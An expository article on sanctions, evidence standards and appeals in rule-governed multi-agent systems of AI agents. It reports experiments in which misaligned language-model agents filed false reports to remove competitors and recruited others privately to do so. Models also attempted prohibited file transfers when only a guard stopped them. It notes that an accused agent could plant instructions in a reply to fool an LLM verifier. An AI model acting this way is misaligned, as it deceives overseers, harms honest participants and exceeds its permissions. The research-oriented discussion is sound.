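# Sanctions and Restorative Paths in Rule-Governed Multi-Agent Systems

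## What sanctions are for, and why permanent exclusion is costly

A rule-governed multi-agent system is a shared environment, such as an online market, a common pool of computing time or a publishing platform, in which many programs act on their own under the same rules. A *sanction* is a penalty or restriction that the rules attach to an established violation. Sanctions range from small fines to *permanent exclusion*, which removes the violator with no way to return. Schemes that stop short of permanent exclusion can offer a *restorative path*, a published way for the violator to regain its full rights.

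### Agents, operators and rules

An *agent* is a program that acts on its own in a shared environment. For decades, developers wrote out an agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. Many agents now run on a large language model (LLM) instead. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) observe in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that the behaviour of these agents comes from what the model learned in training, and that prompts, memory and tools then refine it. Nobody can predict that behaviour from the code, so designers have to test such an agent to learn how it reacts to a fine.

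When an agent cannot learn from a sanction, its *operator*, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and answers for it, has to. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out a protocol for knowledge bases that agents write and review together. Because many agents keep no memory between interactions, and so may not remember being sanctioned, the protocol has the platform publish each agent's standing and notify the operator when sanctions become serious. It makes both agents and operators responsible for checking that standing.

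A *rule*, called a *norm* in much of the literature, sets out what an agent must, may or must not do. An agent in *good standing* is under no sanction and has full rights to participate.

Definitions of a sanction vary. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, include any positive or negative reaction to compliance or violation, even a reward. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, include only penalties that are imposed after collusion is detected and established, and that make the expected payoff of colluding lower than that of complying. The narrower definition rightly requires a finding before a penalty, but it excludes some restrictions that are worth imposing even on an agent that no payoff can influence.

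Such rules are still needed when each agent behaves well. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that language models that are each safe on their own can still fail together, because one model's output becomes the next one's input and small deviations grow along the way. They point to simulated markets in which separately trained agents settled on prices above the competitive level. The paper itself is conceptual and reports no experiment.

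### Regimentation and enforcement

Some rules need no sanction because software makes them impossible to break. Researchers on electronic institutions, environments where software agents trade or negotiate under explicit rules, call this *regimentation*. Under the alternative, *enforcement*, agents can break a rule, but doing so brings a reaction.

*Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, by Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, describes how AMELI, a platform for running electronic institutions, works by regimentation. A program called a governor mediates each agent's dealings with the others and forwards only the messages that the protocol allows at that point, so a bid made when bidding is closed never reaches the auctioneer. The paper's example of enforcement is an agent that smokes where smoking is illegal. Nothing prevents the agent from smoking, but the platform registers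 the violation, and an enforcer agent must then take 50 credits from the smoker.

Regimentation guarantees compliance, but it has limits. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) names the payment of taxes as a duty that no institution can regiment. It also shows that a barrier can do more harm than the violations it prevents. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by having the deliverer wait while the addressee opens and checks each parcel, but every delivery would take much longer. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional design, adds that a barrier doesn't allow for exceptions, such as a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* also points out that when agents are able to break a rule, the platform can give a better reputation to those that keep it.

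Most designers will therefore regiment some rules and enforce the rest. Grossi and colleagues write this as

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

Here S is the full set of rules, Regiment(S) is the subset that software makes impossible to break, and the backslash removes that subset from S. Enforce(X) is the remaining rules X plus rules for checking for violations and reacting to them. In one of the paper's examples, the basic rule forbids using racial data to allocate organs to patients. A check rule requires an inspecting authority to carry out random checks every two months, and a reaction rule fines any hospital that uses such data.

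Enforcement thus produces more rules, which people or programs can also break. A chess referee may overlook an illegal move, so a tournament may need a committee above the referee. Grossi and colleagues considered one level of enforcement sufficient for electronic institutions because they assumed that the designer programs the referees and can rely on them. They noted that this assumption would no longer hold if institutions delegated enforcement to outside agents. The assumption looks weak today, since developers already use language models to supervise other models, and Bisconti and colleagues warn that the supervisors can inherit the biases of the models they watch. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) places the current governance of LLM agents in the same lineage as AMELI. It cautions that researchers in this tradition asserted by construction, and at most verified formally, that institutional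 guarantees do not depend on what goes on inside the agents.

### Deterrence, containment and repair

A response to a violation can serve three purposes. *Deterrence* prevents violations by making them unprofitable in expectation. *Containment* limits the harm an agent can do, whether or not the agent responds to incentives. *Repair* remedies the damage, usually through *restitution*, in which the violator returns what it wrongly gained or compensates for the loss it caused.

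An auction shows how these can call for different measures. According to Aldewereld and colleagues, an agent that wins a lot and then does not pay may lack the money, have no further use for the item, or have disconnected, by accident or on purpose.

To make sure sellers are paid, Aldewereld and colleagues propose that every agent pay a deposit when it enters the auction house and get it back on leaving if it has committed no violation. If a winning bidder does not pay, the auction house uses that bidder's deposit to pay the seller, even if the bidder has vanished.

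The deposit alone does little to deter careless bidding. If the house takes exactly the price from it and hands over the item, the buyer ends up where prompt payment would have left it, so a careless bidder risks nothing. To deter carelessness, the house has to take more than the price, for example by adding a fine or keeping the whole deposit. Neither charge stops a faulty agent from repeatedly winning lots it cannot pay for, so the house also has to block the agent's bids until the operator has fixed the fault, though the block does not compensate the seller.

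Designers can easily leave out repair. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* notes that an earlier scheme obliged certain agents to punish violators but did not cover what the violators might have to do to repair the violation. The rule format that Aldewereld and colleagues use fills this gap, with separate fields for the rule itself, the condition under which an agent has violated it, the means of detection, the sanction and the repairs. The purpose of a sanction also affects who receives the money. According to Grossi and colleagues, the institution keeps a fine that serves only to discourage, but acts as a mediator when the violator has to compensate someone.

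Prevention and containment are easy to confuse because either can bring the number of completed violations to zero. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) separates them in an experiment in which language models had to pass a confidential file to one of two specialists. One specialist was inside the model's own organisation. The other was more valuable but outside it, and the rules prohibited sending the file there without approval. When the prompt stated the rule in detail, the models made no prohibited attempts in 384 episodes. When a software guard instead checked each transfer against the original permission, the models made prohibited attempts in 51 of 384 episodes, and the guard stopped every one. The experiment does not test deterrence itself, since no sanction followed an attempt, but it shows that an agent's lack of violations behind a barrier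 is weak evidence of how it would act without one.

Johnson's scheme of sanctions reflects this distinction. The prospect of losing privileges is meant to deter agents that retain memory and operators who are attentive. For the others, the same measures serve as containment, since a rate limit slows harmful contributions and a suspension stops them. Johnson's 100-agent simulation did not test the sanctions, so this part of the protocol remains a proposal.

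### The costs of permanent exclusion

Removal from a system can be partial or temporary. Idowu and colleagues describe three degrees of removal for AI agents: segregation from high-value dealings under closer scrutiny, temporary removal, and permanent debarment for repeat or severe violators. Human institutions may choose a limited term even after serious misconduct. In two cases that Idowu and colleagues cite, the World Bank debarred one contractor for two years over collusion and fraud, and another for four and a half years over collusion and corruption. Removal with no end date has four drawbacks that a limited suspension avoids or reduces.

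When a group permanently excludes an agent, it loses a useful member. An agent that has broken one rule may do most of its work well, and may do even the task in question properly if given another chance. In the experiment by Abdullah X, the same model stayed in control after the guard had blocked a prohibited transfer, and it could choose again. It completed the task by a permitted route in 44 of the 51 episodes, and the other seven ended without completion or a violation. Expelling the model at the first attempt would have lost those 44 completions unless another agent had taken over. The proportion may well be lower in an open market, because the episodes lasted six actions or fewer and an authorised alternative remained available.

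Permanent exclusion makes errors final. Every method of detection produces some *false flags*, findings of violation against agents that complied. Other agents did break the rule, but because of a software fault. Johnson would quarantine these for a limited time, with less voting weight and a low priority for their contributions, and let them return to full participation after repair. Idowu and colleagues also consider it nearly impossible to determine whether LLM agents colluded on purpose or stumbled into a profitable pattern. A platform can shorten a temporary sanction when better evidence arrives. *Institutional AI* (2026) provides for this in its governance graph, a public map of the statuses an agent can hold and the moves between them. Permanent exclusion also cuts off a source of such evidence, because an excluded agent cannot build up a record that might cast doubt on the finding.

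The threat of exclusion deters an agent because it would lose future earnings, so the threat has no further effect once exclusion is certain. Suppose an agent has committed one serious violation and its operator expects the platform to discover it within a week. More violations during that week add nothing to the penalty, so the threat gives the operator no reason to refrain from them. A similar problem arises if every violation leads to exclusion, since a large theft is then punished no more severely than a small one. Both problems assume that the agent or its operator looks ahead, and a platform that removes violators and freezes their pending transactions as soon as it finds a violation leaves them little time to commit more. Graduated sanctions, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom identified in her field studies of shared resources, start low and rise with the gravity or repetition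 of violations, so a further penalty is always available for the next violation.

Permanent exclusion also gives operators a reason to return under a new name. An operator who can come back in a month may prefer to wait, but one who is excluded permanently can return only under a new identity, which is easy to arrange for software. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who changes 1% of the parameters of a sanctioned "Model A" and deploys it as "Model A.1" with a fresh reputation. Escaping a bad record by taking a new identity is called *whitewashing*, and it leaves the platform with the same agent but without its history.

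### The case for exclusion

Permanent exclusion nevertheless has solid advantages. It is simple to run, because the platform needs only a list of barred identities and a check when agents enter. The platform does not have to decide how long an exclusion should last, supervise a probation or judge whether an agent has improved. Permanent exclusion is also predictable, since participants know in advance what a given violation leads to and nobody can negotiate a return.

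Above all, a ban contains harm however the agent works internally, provided that the barrier holds. Grossi and colleagues stress that no one can guarantee how a sanction will affect every agent that might join, because different developers build agents differently. A fine influences only an agent or operator for whom money is scarce. Probation, in their view, makes no sense for most agents, which will not treat it as a warning. They have the same reservation about a ban as a deterrent, since it fails if the agent can reach its goals without access.

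Much of this advantage does not require permanent exclusion. A suspension keeps an agent out just as effectively while it lasts, and the platform can require proof that the operator has fixed the fault before lifting it. Permanence adds protection in two narrower cases, when the platform cannot reliably tell whether the agent has changed, or when one more violation could do more harm than all of the agent's future work would be worth.

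### An example market

We can quantify these considerations with a small example market, using illustrative figures rather than data from a real platform. Agents trade in rounds, and in each round every agent in good standing either complies or commits a violation.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Payoff per round of a complying agent in good standing | 10 |
| Additional payoff from a violation | 4 |
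| Probability that the platform detects a violation | 0.25 |
| Probability per round of a false flag against a complying agent | 0.02 |
| Weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's | 0.95 |

An agent that commits a violation earns 14 in that round instead of 10. The detection probability is the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, so a violation that the platform notices but cannot establish counts as undetected. A false flag leads to the same sanction as a correct one, because the platform cannot tell them apart when it makes its finding. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.95, so a payoff two rounds away is worth about 0.90 of the same payoff now. An agent outside the market earns nothing there. The designer still has to choose the sanction's form, size and duration in rounds.

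## Establishing a violation: evidence, false reports and the right to reply

How often a platform catches violators and how often it wrongly flags innocent agents both depend on its procedure. The designer has to decide what opens a case, who may report a violation, who checks the report, how strong the evidence must be for each sanction, and how the accused can respond.

### What opens a case

Some violations can be proved from the platform's records alone. If a buyer must pay within two rounds, the ledger shows whether the money arrived, so the entry that opens the case also proves the violation. Designers can make more violations provable this way by writing rules about acts that the platform records. For example, a breach of a rule against sending price plans to a competitor can be proved with a copy of the message, without the judgement about intent that a rule against price collusion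 requires.

Many rules still need judgement. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, by Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, uses the example of Wikipedia, which has no crisp definition of a violation and where participants may legitimately disagree about borderline cases. Participants also have little reason to check for violations, since checking takes effort and mostly benefits others. To give them an incentive, the paper draws on scrip systems, in which participants earn and spend an internal currency, and on peer prediction. Peer prediction rewards a reviewer according to how well its verdict predicts another reviewer's verdict on the same item, so a platform can reward careful work without knowing the right answer. Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence than a ledger entry, because reviewers that run on the same model may make the same mistake.

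Random inspections can also open a case. They can uncover violations that nobody reports, and a rival cannot steer them towards a particular agent. But each inspection takes the same resources whether or not it finds anything, so most platforms will also want reports from participants.

### False reports by misaligned agents

Competitors see a good deal of each other's conduct, but they also gain when a rival leaves the market. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested how language-model agents use a reporting system under these conditions. They built three simulated environments:

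- In the social media environment, each agent advertises a product and 64 simulated users vote for the post they prefer.
- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answer the same request and five simulated users pick the better answer.
- In the fishing environment, agents harvest from a shared lake whose stock regrows but collapses if they take too much.

The researchers gave the agents written rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and terms, and a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries. Any agent could report any other, with a written reason. Removal was the only penalty, and it ended the target's earnings for the rest of the run. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting with eight random seeds.

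Half the agents in each run were compliant and half were misaligned, meaning that they tended to pursue their goals without regard for the rules. The researchers made some of the misaligned agents by fine-tuning an existing model, or training it further, on examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. The compliant agents in those runs received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. Other misaligned agents received one of three prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs, the next hinted that it could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the most explicit told it to file reports for that purpose. Three environments and four kinds of misaligned agent gave 12 settings.

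The fine-tuned misaligned agents broke the rules more often than the compliant agents. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed a much higher proportion of false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent to get rid of a competitor. One reported an agent whose post about a speaker might draw customers away from its own product. When any report was enough to remove an agent, the platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as misaligned ones.

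In the fishing environment, by contrast, the fine-tuned misaligned agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, because a rival that overfishes reduces everyone's catch, while in the other two environments an agent benefits from the removal of any competitor, compliant or not. A platform could therefore give more weight to a report from an agent that the alleged violation would have harmed. It should not rely on this, because agents with the mildest aggressive prompt filed false reports indiscriminately even when fishing, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

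The same pattern appeared with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. The false-report labels are less certain. A report counted as false if GPT-5-mini, judging the transcripts afterwards, found no violation by the target. A more expensive judge agreed with its verdicts on 81 to 89% of the agents, and most disagreements were over violations that GPT-5-mini had missed. Some of the reports counted as false were therefore probably accurate, though this can hardly explain the gap between the two kinds of agent.

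### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The simplest, Naive, removes an agent as soon as anyone reports it.

Checked adds a verifier, a very small language model that reads the rules, the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's reason. It returns 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation, and only a 1 leads to the target's removal. Reporters face no penalty for a rejected report, so they can file another in the next round. Backfire adds a penalty by removing the reporter when the verifier finds the report invalid.

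RepVote instead keeps a reputation for each agent as a reporter, which starts at 2/3. When agents report a target, the platform adds their reputations to a running total for that target and calls the verifier only once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same target or has to report it repeatedly. After the check, the platform raises or lowers the reputation of every agent that contributed. EscRepVote works the same way, except that a false report lowers reputation by more than a valid one raises it, and each further false report weighs more than the last.

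The researchers compared the mechanisms by tracking the shares of violators and of compliant agents that each one had removed as a run went on. They plotted the share of violators against the share of compliant agents, measured the area under the curve, and divided it by the area that random removal would have produced over the same range. A score of 1 is no better than random removal, and higher scores are better.

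| Mechanism | Social, fine-tuned | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Lowest of 12 settings | Highest of 12 settings | Settings with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

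Even a weak verifier helps. Checked scored higher than Naive in 11 settings and the same, to two decimals, in the twelfth.

Backfire is the riskiest choice. It had the best score in five of the six settings in which the prompt hinted at or demanded abuse, because agents that file many false reports are soon removed. But it also had the lowest score overall, 0.72 with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment, which is worse than removing agents at random. Backfire punishes an honest mistake as severely as a fabrication, and it removes an honest reporter whenever the verifier errs.

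EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in the other it missed second place by 0.01. An agent that makes a false report loses influence over later cases but is never removed for it. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's computing time than Checked in eight settings, although the ratio ranged from 0.63 to 1.71.

Small differences in these scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with four seeds instead of eight, its score in one chatbot setting was 3.13 instead of 3.93. The better argument for EscRepVote is that its score stayed well above 1 in every setting, which matters to a designer who does not know what kind of abuse to expect. They did not test any of these mechanisms with milder penalties, leaving throttling and temporary suspension to later work. They expect such penalties to make false positives less harmful but also to weaken the incentive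 to comply.

### How a reporter regains its reputation

EscRepVote calculates an agent's reputation as

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed, and f is the number it has rejected. A newcomer has v = 0 and f = 0, so its score is 2/3. The 3 before the bracket is the penalty factor, so the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. An agent with f false reports needs 3f(f + 1) confirmed reports to regain its starting score, which we find by setting the formula equal to 2/3 and solving for v.

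| False reports | Reputation with no valid reports | Reports at that weight needed to trigger a check | Valid reports needed to regain 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 2/21 | 7 | 36 |
| 4 | 2/33 | 11 | 60 |

With two false reports and 18 valid ones, for example, the reputation is (2 + 18) / (3 + 18 + 9) = 20/30.

The steep increase limits how many false reports an agent can mix with honest ones. Under RepVote, an agent can keep its reputation at 2/3 by filing two valid reports for every false one, so 100 of its 300 reports could be false. Under EscRepVote, only 9 could be.

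The same rule makes recovery very slow for an agent that has reformed, for instance because its operator has replaced the model. After two false reports, filing 18 valid ones within 15 rounds would mean more than one per round. Since the platform removes every agent it finds in violation, a run with 16 agents doesn't contain 18 possible targets. Recovery also gets harder as the market improves, because there are fewer violations to report. A report from an agent with a reputation of 1/6 does not trigger a check by itself, so a correct report may earn no credit until other agents support it.

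On long-lived platforms, EscRepVote also penalises honest agents that make occasional mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the reputation of any agent that files a constant proportion of false reports tends towards zero. They present this as protection against abuse, but the proof applies whether or not the false reports are deliberate. After 120 reports, an agent that is right 95% of the time has filed 114 valid reports and six false ones, but it needs 126 valid ones to keep its reputation at 2/3. Its reputation keeps falling from then on, even if it is conscientious.

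Designers who adopt the formula should therefore change how agents recover. One option is to let false reports expire, so that f counts only those from a recent period. The period has to be long, because an agent that knows when its last false report expires can time the next one. Another option is to assign review tasks to agents with a low reputation, including cases for which the platform already has the answer. A correct verdict of "no violation" could then count as a valid report, so the agent could recover without accusing anyone. Ye and Steinhardt suggested compulsory peer review to gather more evidence, but did not test it.

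An agent's reputation as a reporter should also stay separate from its good standing. An agent whose reports are unreliable may still trade honestly, so the platform can ignore its reports without restricting its trades, as long as the agent has another way to call attention to violations against it.

### How much proof each sanction needs

A platform doesn't need the same certainty for every sanction. In US public procurement, for example, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026) sets different standards of evidence for suspending and debarring contractors. An agency can suspend a contractor on "adequate evidence" while an investigation or legal proceeding is pending. To debar one, which means excluding it for a specified period, the agency needs a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the misconduct is more likely than not, unless a conviction or civil judgment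 already supports the case. Cohen Seglias' *Government Contracting Database*, a law firm's reference work, attributes the heavier burden to the severity of debarment. According to a federal comparison of the two measures on the legal site PocketLaw, the suspending official must also conclude that immediate action is necessary to protect the federal interest.

Severity is only part of the reason for having two standards. The other part is whether the platform can correct a mistake later, which we can show with the example market. Suppose a violator that stays in the market costs the others 30 per round, and an inquiry takes five rounds. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the accused agent is a violator, and count everyone's losses equally. Suspending the agent during the inquiry wastes 10 per round if it is compliant. Letting it continue costs 30 per round if it is not.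 Suspension therefore has the lower expected cost when

30p > 10(1 − p), or p > 0.25

Both losses last for the same five rounds, so the length of the inquiry cancels out.

After the inquiry, suppose that the platform has to choose between permanent exclusion and readmission. If it wrongly excludes a compliant agent, the loss of 10 per round never ends, and with each round weighted at 0.95 of the one before, this comes to 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200. If it wrongly readmits a violator, it can still catch the agent later. Suppose the violator offends in every round, and the platform detects this with a probability of 0.25 per round and then excludes it. The expected cost is 30 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.75), or about 104. Permanent exclusion then has the lower expected cost when

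104p > 200(1 − p), or p > 0.66

An agent that is 40% likely to be a violator should therefore be suspended from the market during the inquiry, but 40% is far too low for permanent exclusion. The threshold for permanent exclusion is higher because the platform can still catch a violator that it wrongly readmits, but cannot undo a wrong permanent exclusion. If a violator makes the others lose 1,000 per round instead of 30, the thresholds fall to about 1% for suspension and 5% for permanent exclusion, so a platform that faces very large losses may have to exclude agents on weak evidence.

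The lower standard for suspension is defensible only if the inquiry has a deadline. Without one, the platform can suspend an agent indefinitely on evidence too weak to justify exclusion.

It also leaves room for false reports. If one accusation from a rival were enough, a false report would give the reporter five rounds with less competition. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies should consider how much information they have, how credible it is and whether other evidence corroborates the important allegations, and the official need not suspend even when there is cause. A platform could likewise require corroboration from its own logs or from reporters with different operators. Several reports against one agent may not be independent. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few misaligned agents use private messages to recruit others to report a competitor.

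Separate standards would also make better use of an uncertain verdict. In Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms, a score of 0.5 does not lead to removal, which is sensible when removal is the only penalty. A platform with milder sanctions could respond with a short suspension. It would first need to measure how often cases with that score are real violations, because a language model's 0.5 is a label and may not correspond to a probability of 50%.

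### Notice and reply

The timing of the reply can follow the same logic. Under the US rules, the official usually suspends a contractor first and then promptly notifies it, but sends a notice of proposed debarment before making the final decision. A platform could immediately suspend an agent that may do further harm, but should hear from the operator before excluding the agent permanently.

According to the procurement site SamSearch, a suspension notice must name the cause, explain that the measure is temporary, describe its effect and give the contractor 30 days to respond. It must describe the alleged irregularities in enough detail for the contractor to know what they are, but without revealing the government's evidence. The contractor has to answer with specific facts that contradict the notice. In some cases, the contractor can also bring counsel and witnesses and confront the people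 the agency presents.

Platforms face a similar trade-off over how much to disclose. An operator that learns the exact threshold that triggered an alert can tell its agent to stay just below it. But a notice that mentions only "suspicious activity" gives an innocent operator nothing to answer. The notice should at least identify the rule, the time and the recorded act, and it should go to the operator as well as the agent.

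In the mechanisms that Ye and Steinhardt tested, the verifier reads the reporter's reason but receives no statement from the target, so the target's recent actions are the only evidence that could contradict a persuasive accusation. Whether letting the target reply would reduce wrongful removals remains untested.

### What discussion changed in human groups

There is experimental evidence that discussing sanctions improves how people use them. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024) had 72 groups of four students play a computer game. Players collected tokens, worth two US cents each, from a shared field where they regrew as long as enough remained. When penalties were available, a player could give up one token to take two from another.

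The groups began the game in one of three conditions. Some could chat and impose penalties, some could do neither, and some could impose penalties but not chat, which led to uncoordinated and spiteful penalties. Groups in the last two conditions could do both in the second phase. In every condition, about half of the groups received guidance when they were able to chat. The researchers told them to discuss whether, how and why to use penalties, to give the player imposing a penalty and the player receiving it an equal chance to explain themselves, and to listen and settle disputes constructively.

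While chat was available, the guided groups collected a median of 397.67 tokens per round, net of penalties, compared with 348.00 in the unguided groups. Of the 37 guided groups, 19 (51%) agreed on a system of sanctions, compared with 5 of the 35 unguided groups (14%). The contrast was greatest among groups that had begun with penalties but no chat. In that subset, 7 of the 12 guided groups agreed on a system, compared with 1 of the 13 unguided groups, and the guided groups collected 420.50 tokens per round, compared with 351.67. Guided groups also rated their use of penalties as slightly more legitimate (5.88 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.50).

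The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from hearing the accused. Groups were also told to consider whether they needed penalties at all, and any part of the guidance could have made the difference. The penalties were worth a few cents, and the participants were students at one university. The groups did not have to find out who had done what, because everyone could see the penalties and harvests on the screen. DeCaro and colleagues tested whether a group learns to use sanctions well, not whether a hearing leads to correct findings.

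### What a hearing can do for a software agent

For software agents, these results apply mainly to the operators, who can discuss a rule, come to understand why it exists and accept a sanction as fair. An agent that keeps a memory between interactions may also act differently after an explanation, but a designer would have to test that.

A hearing can still supply facts that the platform lacks. The operator may have a log showing that an outside service gave the agent a wrong price, or evidence that somebody else took control of the account. A reply may also show that the rule was ambiguous, in which case the platform should clarify it and possibly withdraw the sanction.

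An agent's reply cannot establish that it is sincere. When a language model explains why it broke a rule, it generates new text, which may be plausible without describing what caused the violation. It can generate an apology just as easily. A promise to comply means little unless the operator changes something that affects the agent's behaviour, such as its prompt, model or permissions, and the platform can check the change.

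A written reply can mislead the verifier. If the verifier is a language model, the accused agent could include instructions for it in the reply or invent a convincing excuse. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could target the verifier directly and that their experiments do not cover this. A platform can reduce the risk by asking for replies in a fixed form, in which each claim refers to a log entry, transaction or document that the platform can check. It can send free text to a human reviewer.

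### Appeals

An appeal is useful only if it can change the decision, and sending the same file back to the same model will often reproduce the same error. Ye and Steinhardt suggest a cheap filter followed by a more expensive arbiter, which suits appeals well because only contested cases reach the arbiter. For permanent exclusion, the arbiter should probably be a person because a mistake would do serious harm. Since software can appeal every decision at almost no cost, the platform may need to charge a deposit and refund it if the appeal succeeds or was at least reasonable.

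The arbiter also needs a record to review. When a US agency debars a contractor, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires it to specify the reasons, the period and the effective dates. A platform should record the same information, along with the evidence the verifier saw and the version of the model that assessed it. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the finding was wrong or the model has changed.

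When an appeal succeeds, the platform should restore the agent's good standing and consider compensating it. In the example market, a compliant agent loses about 45 by missing five rounds. The platform also has to move the reports against the agent from the confirmed to the rejected count in the reporting agents' records. Otherwise, an agent that removed a competitor with a false report keeps the reputation it gained, and its next accusation will carry more weight.

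## Setting the size and length of a sanction

If a sanction is too small, agents will keep breaking the rule and accept the sanction, but one that is too large harms compliant agents more than necessary when the platform flags them by mistake. The right size depends on how much agents gain from a violation, how often the platform detects violations and how often it flags agents that complied.

### The basic condition for deterrence

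The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The expected utility of an offence is

p × U(Y − s) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, s is the money value of the punishment, and U converts income into utility. For an agent that cares only about its average income, this simplifies to Y − ps. An agent in the example market earns 14 in a round when it violates the rule and 10 when it complies. Violating therefore doesn't pay if 14 − 0.25s is at most 10, which requires a sanction of at least 16. In general, a sanction deters when

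detection probability × sanction ≥ gain from the violation

The gain in this condition is the violator's own, so the harm to others does not affect how large a sanction has to be to deter. That harm matters earlier, in deciding whether to deter the violation at all. Becker's criterion is to choose the policy that minimizes the sum of the net damage from offences (the harm to others minus the offenders' gain), the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments. A violation that earns the violator 4 and costs the other agents 30 is worth preventing. If it cost them only 2, the market as a whole would gain from it, and the designer would do better to permit it and charge for it.

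### What false flags change

An agent that complies still runs some risk of a sanction. In the example market, compliance lowers that risk from 0.25 to 0.02 per round, and only the difference gives the agent a reason to comply. The condition becomes

(d − f) × sanction ≥ gain from the violation

where d is the detection probability and f is the false-flag probability per round. The smallest fine that deters is now 4 / 0.23, or about 17.4, instead of 16. If the platform flagged agents at random, d would equal f and no fine would deter, however large, because complying would not lower an agent's risk.

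Compliant agents also pay some of these fines. If the platform sets the fine at the smallest amount that deters, a complying agent pays on average

f × gain / (d − f) = gain / (d/f − 1)

per round. In the example market, d/f is 12.5, so a complying agent pays about 0.35 per round, or 3.5% of its income.

This formula is useful for comparing detectors, since the burden on complying agents depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose a more sensitive detector catches 40% of violations but flags a complying agent in 10% of rounds. The fine could fall from 17.4 to 13.3, but complying agents would pay 1.33 per round, almost four times as much as before, because the ratio has dropped from 12.5 to 4.

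### Why a suspension can end

A suspension costs an agent future earnings, so its effect depends on how long it lasts. Economists studying cartels worked out how long such a penalty has to be. In a cartel, firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm could earn more by secretly producing extra, so the cartel survives only if its members stand to lose something by cheating.

In an early model by James Friedman, firms that suspect cheating return to ordinary competition permanently. If only cheating can lower the price, nobody cheats and the firms never carry out the threat, so its harshness doesn't reduce their profits. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines what happens when the evidence is unreliable. Firms in this model see the market price but not each other's output, so they can't tell whether a low price reflects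 a rival's overproduction or weak demand. They agree on a trigger price, and when the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods, earning low profits, and then go back to restricting output.

A firm that overproduces gains immediately but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds when the expected loss from a price war offsets the gain from producing a little more. A temporary price war can deter overproduction if firms care enough about future profits. If the punishment were permanent, the first period of very weak demand would end cooperation forever, even though every firm had kept to the agreement.

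Nobody cheats in Green and Porter's equilibrium, but price wars still break out. The firms know that weak demand must have caused the low price, but they compete anyway, because if low prices didn't trigger price wars, each firm could overproduce without consequences.

A platform that deters violations successfully will face the same situation. If almost every agent complies, most of its findings will be false flags, and reviewers may conclude that the sanctions are pointless. The platform should overturn a finding when the evidence supports the agent, because this lowers f. But if it excuses flagged agents merely because most agents comply, it will also excuse violators, and agents will no longer have a reason to comply.

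Platforms have one advantage over the cartel, which is that they can suspend just the agent they have flagged. Firms in the model cannot tell who overproduced, so the punishment applies to all of them.

### Solving the example market

To find the shortest suspension that deters, let V be the value of all present and future earnings to a complying agent in good standing, and let T be the length of a suspension in rounds. The agent earns 10 in the current round. It then starts the next round in good standing with probability 0.98, or has to sit out T rounds with probability 0.02. This gives

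V = 10 + 0.95 × (0.98 × V + 0.02 × 0.95^T × V)

and, solving for V,

V = 10 / (0.05 + 0.02 × (0.95 − 0.95^(T+1)))

This has the same form as Green and Porter's formula for the value of a cartel member. The false-flag probability replaces the probability of a price drop, and earnings during the punishment are zero. A suspension delays the agent's return by T rounds, which costs it

C = (0.95 − 0.95^(T+1)) × V

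A violation raises the probability of suspension by 0.23, so the expected deterrent is 0.23 × C. This must be at least 4. For a two-round suspension, V is 192.9 and C is 17.9, so the expected deterrent is 4.1.

| Length of suspension | Value of a complying agent (V) | Loss from false flags | Cost of one suspension (C) | Expected deterrent, detection 0.25 | Expected deterrent, detection 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
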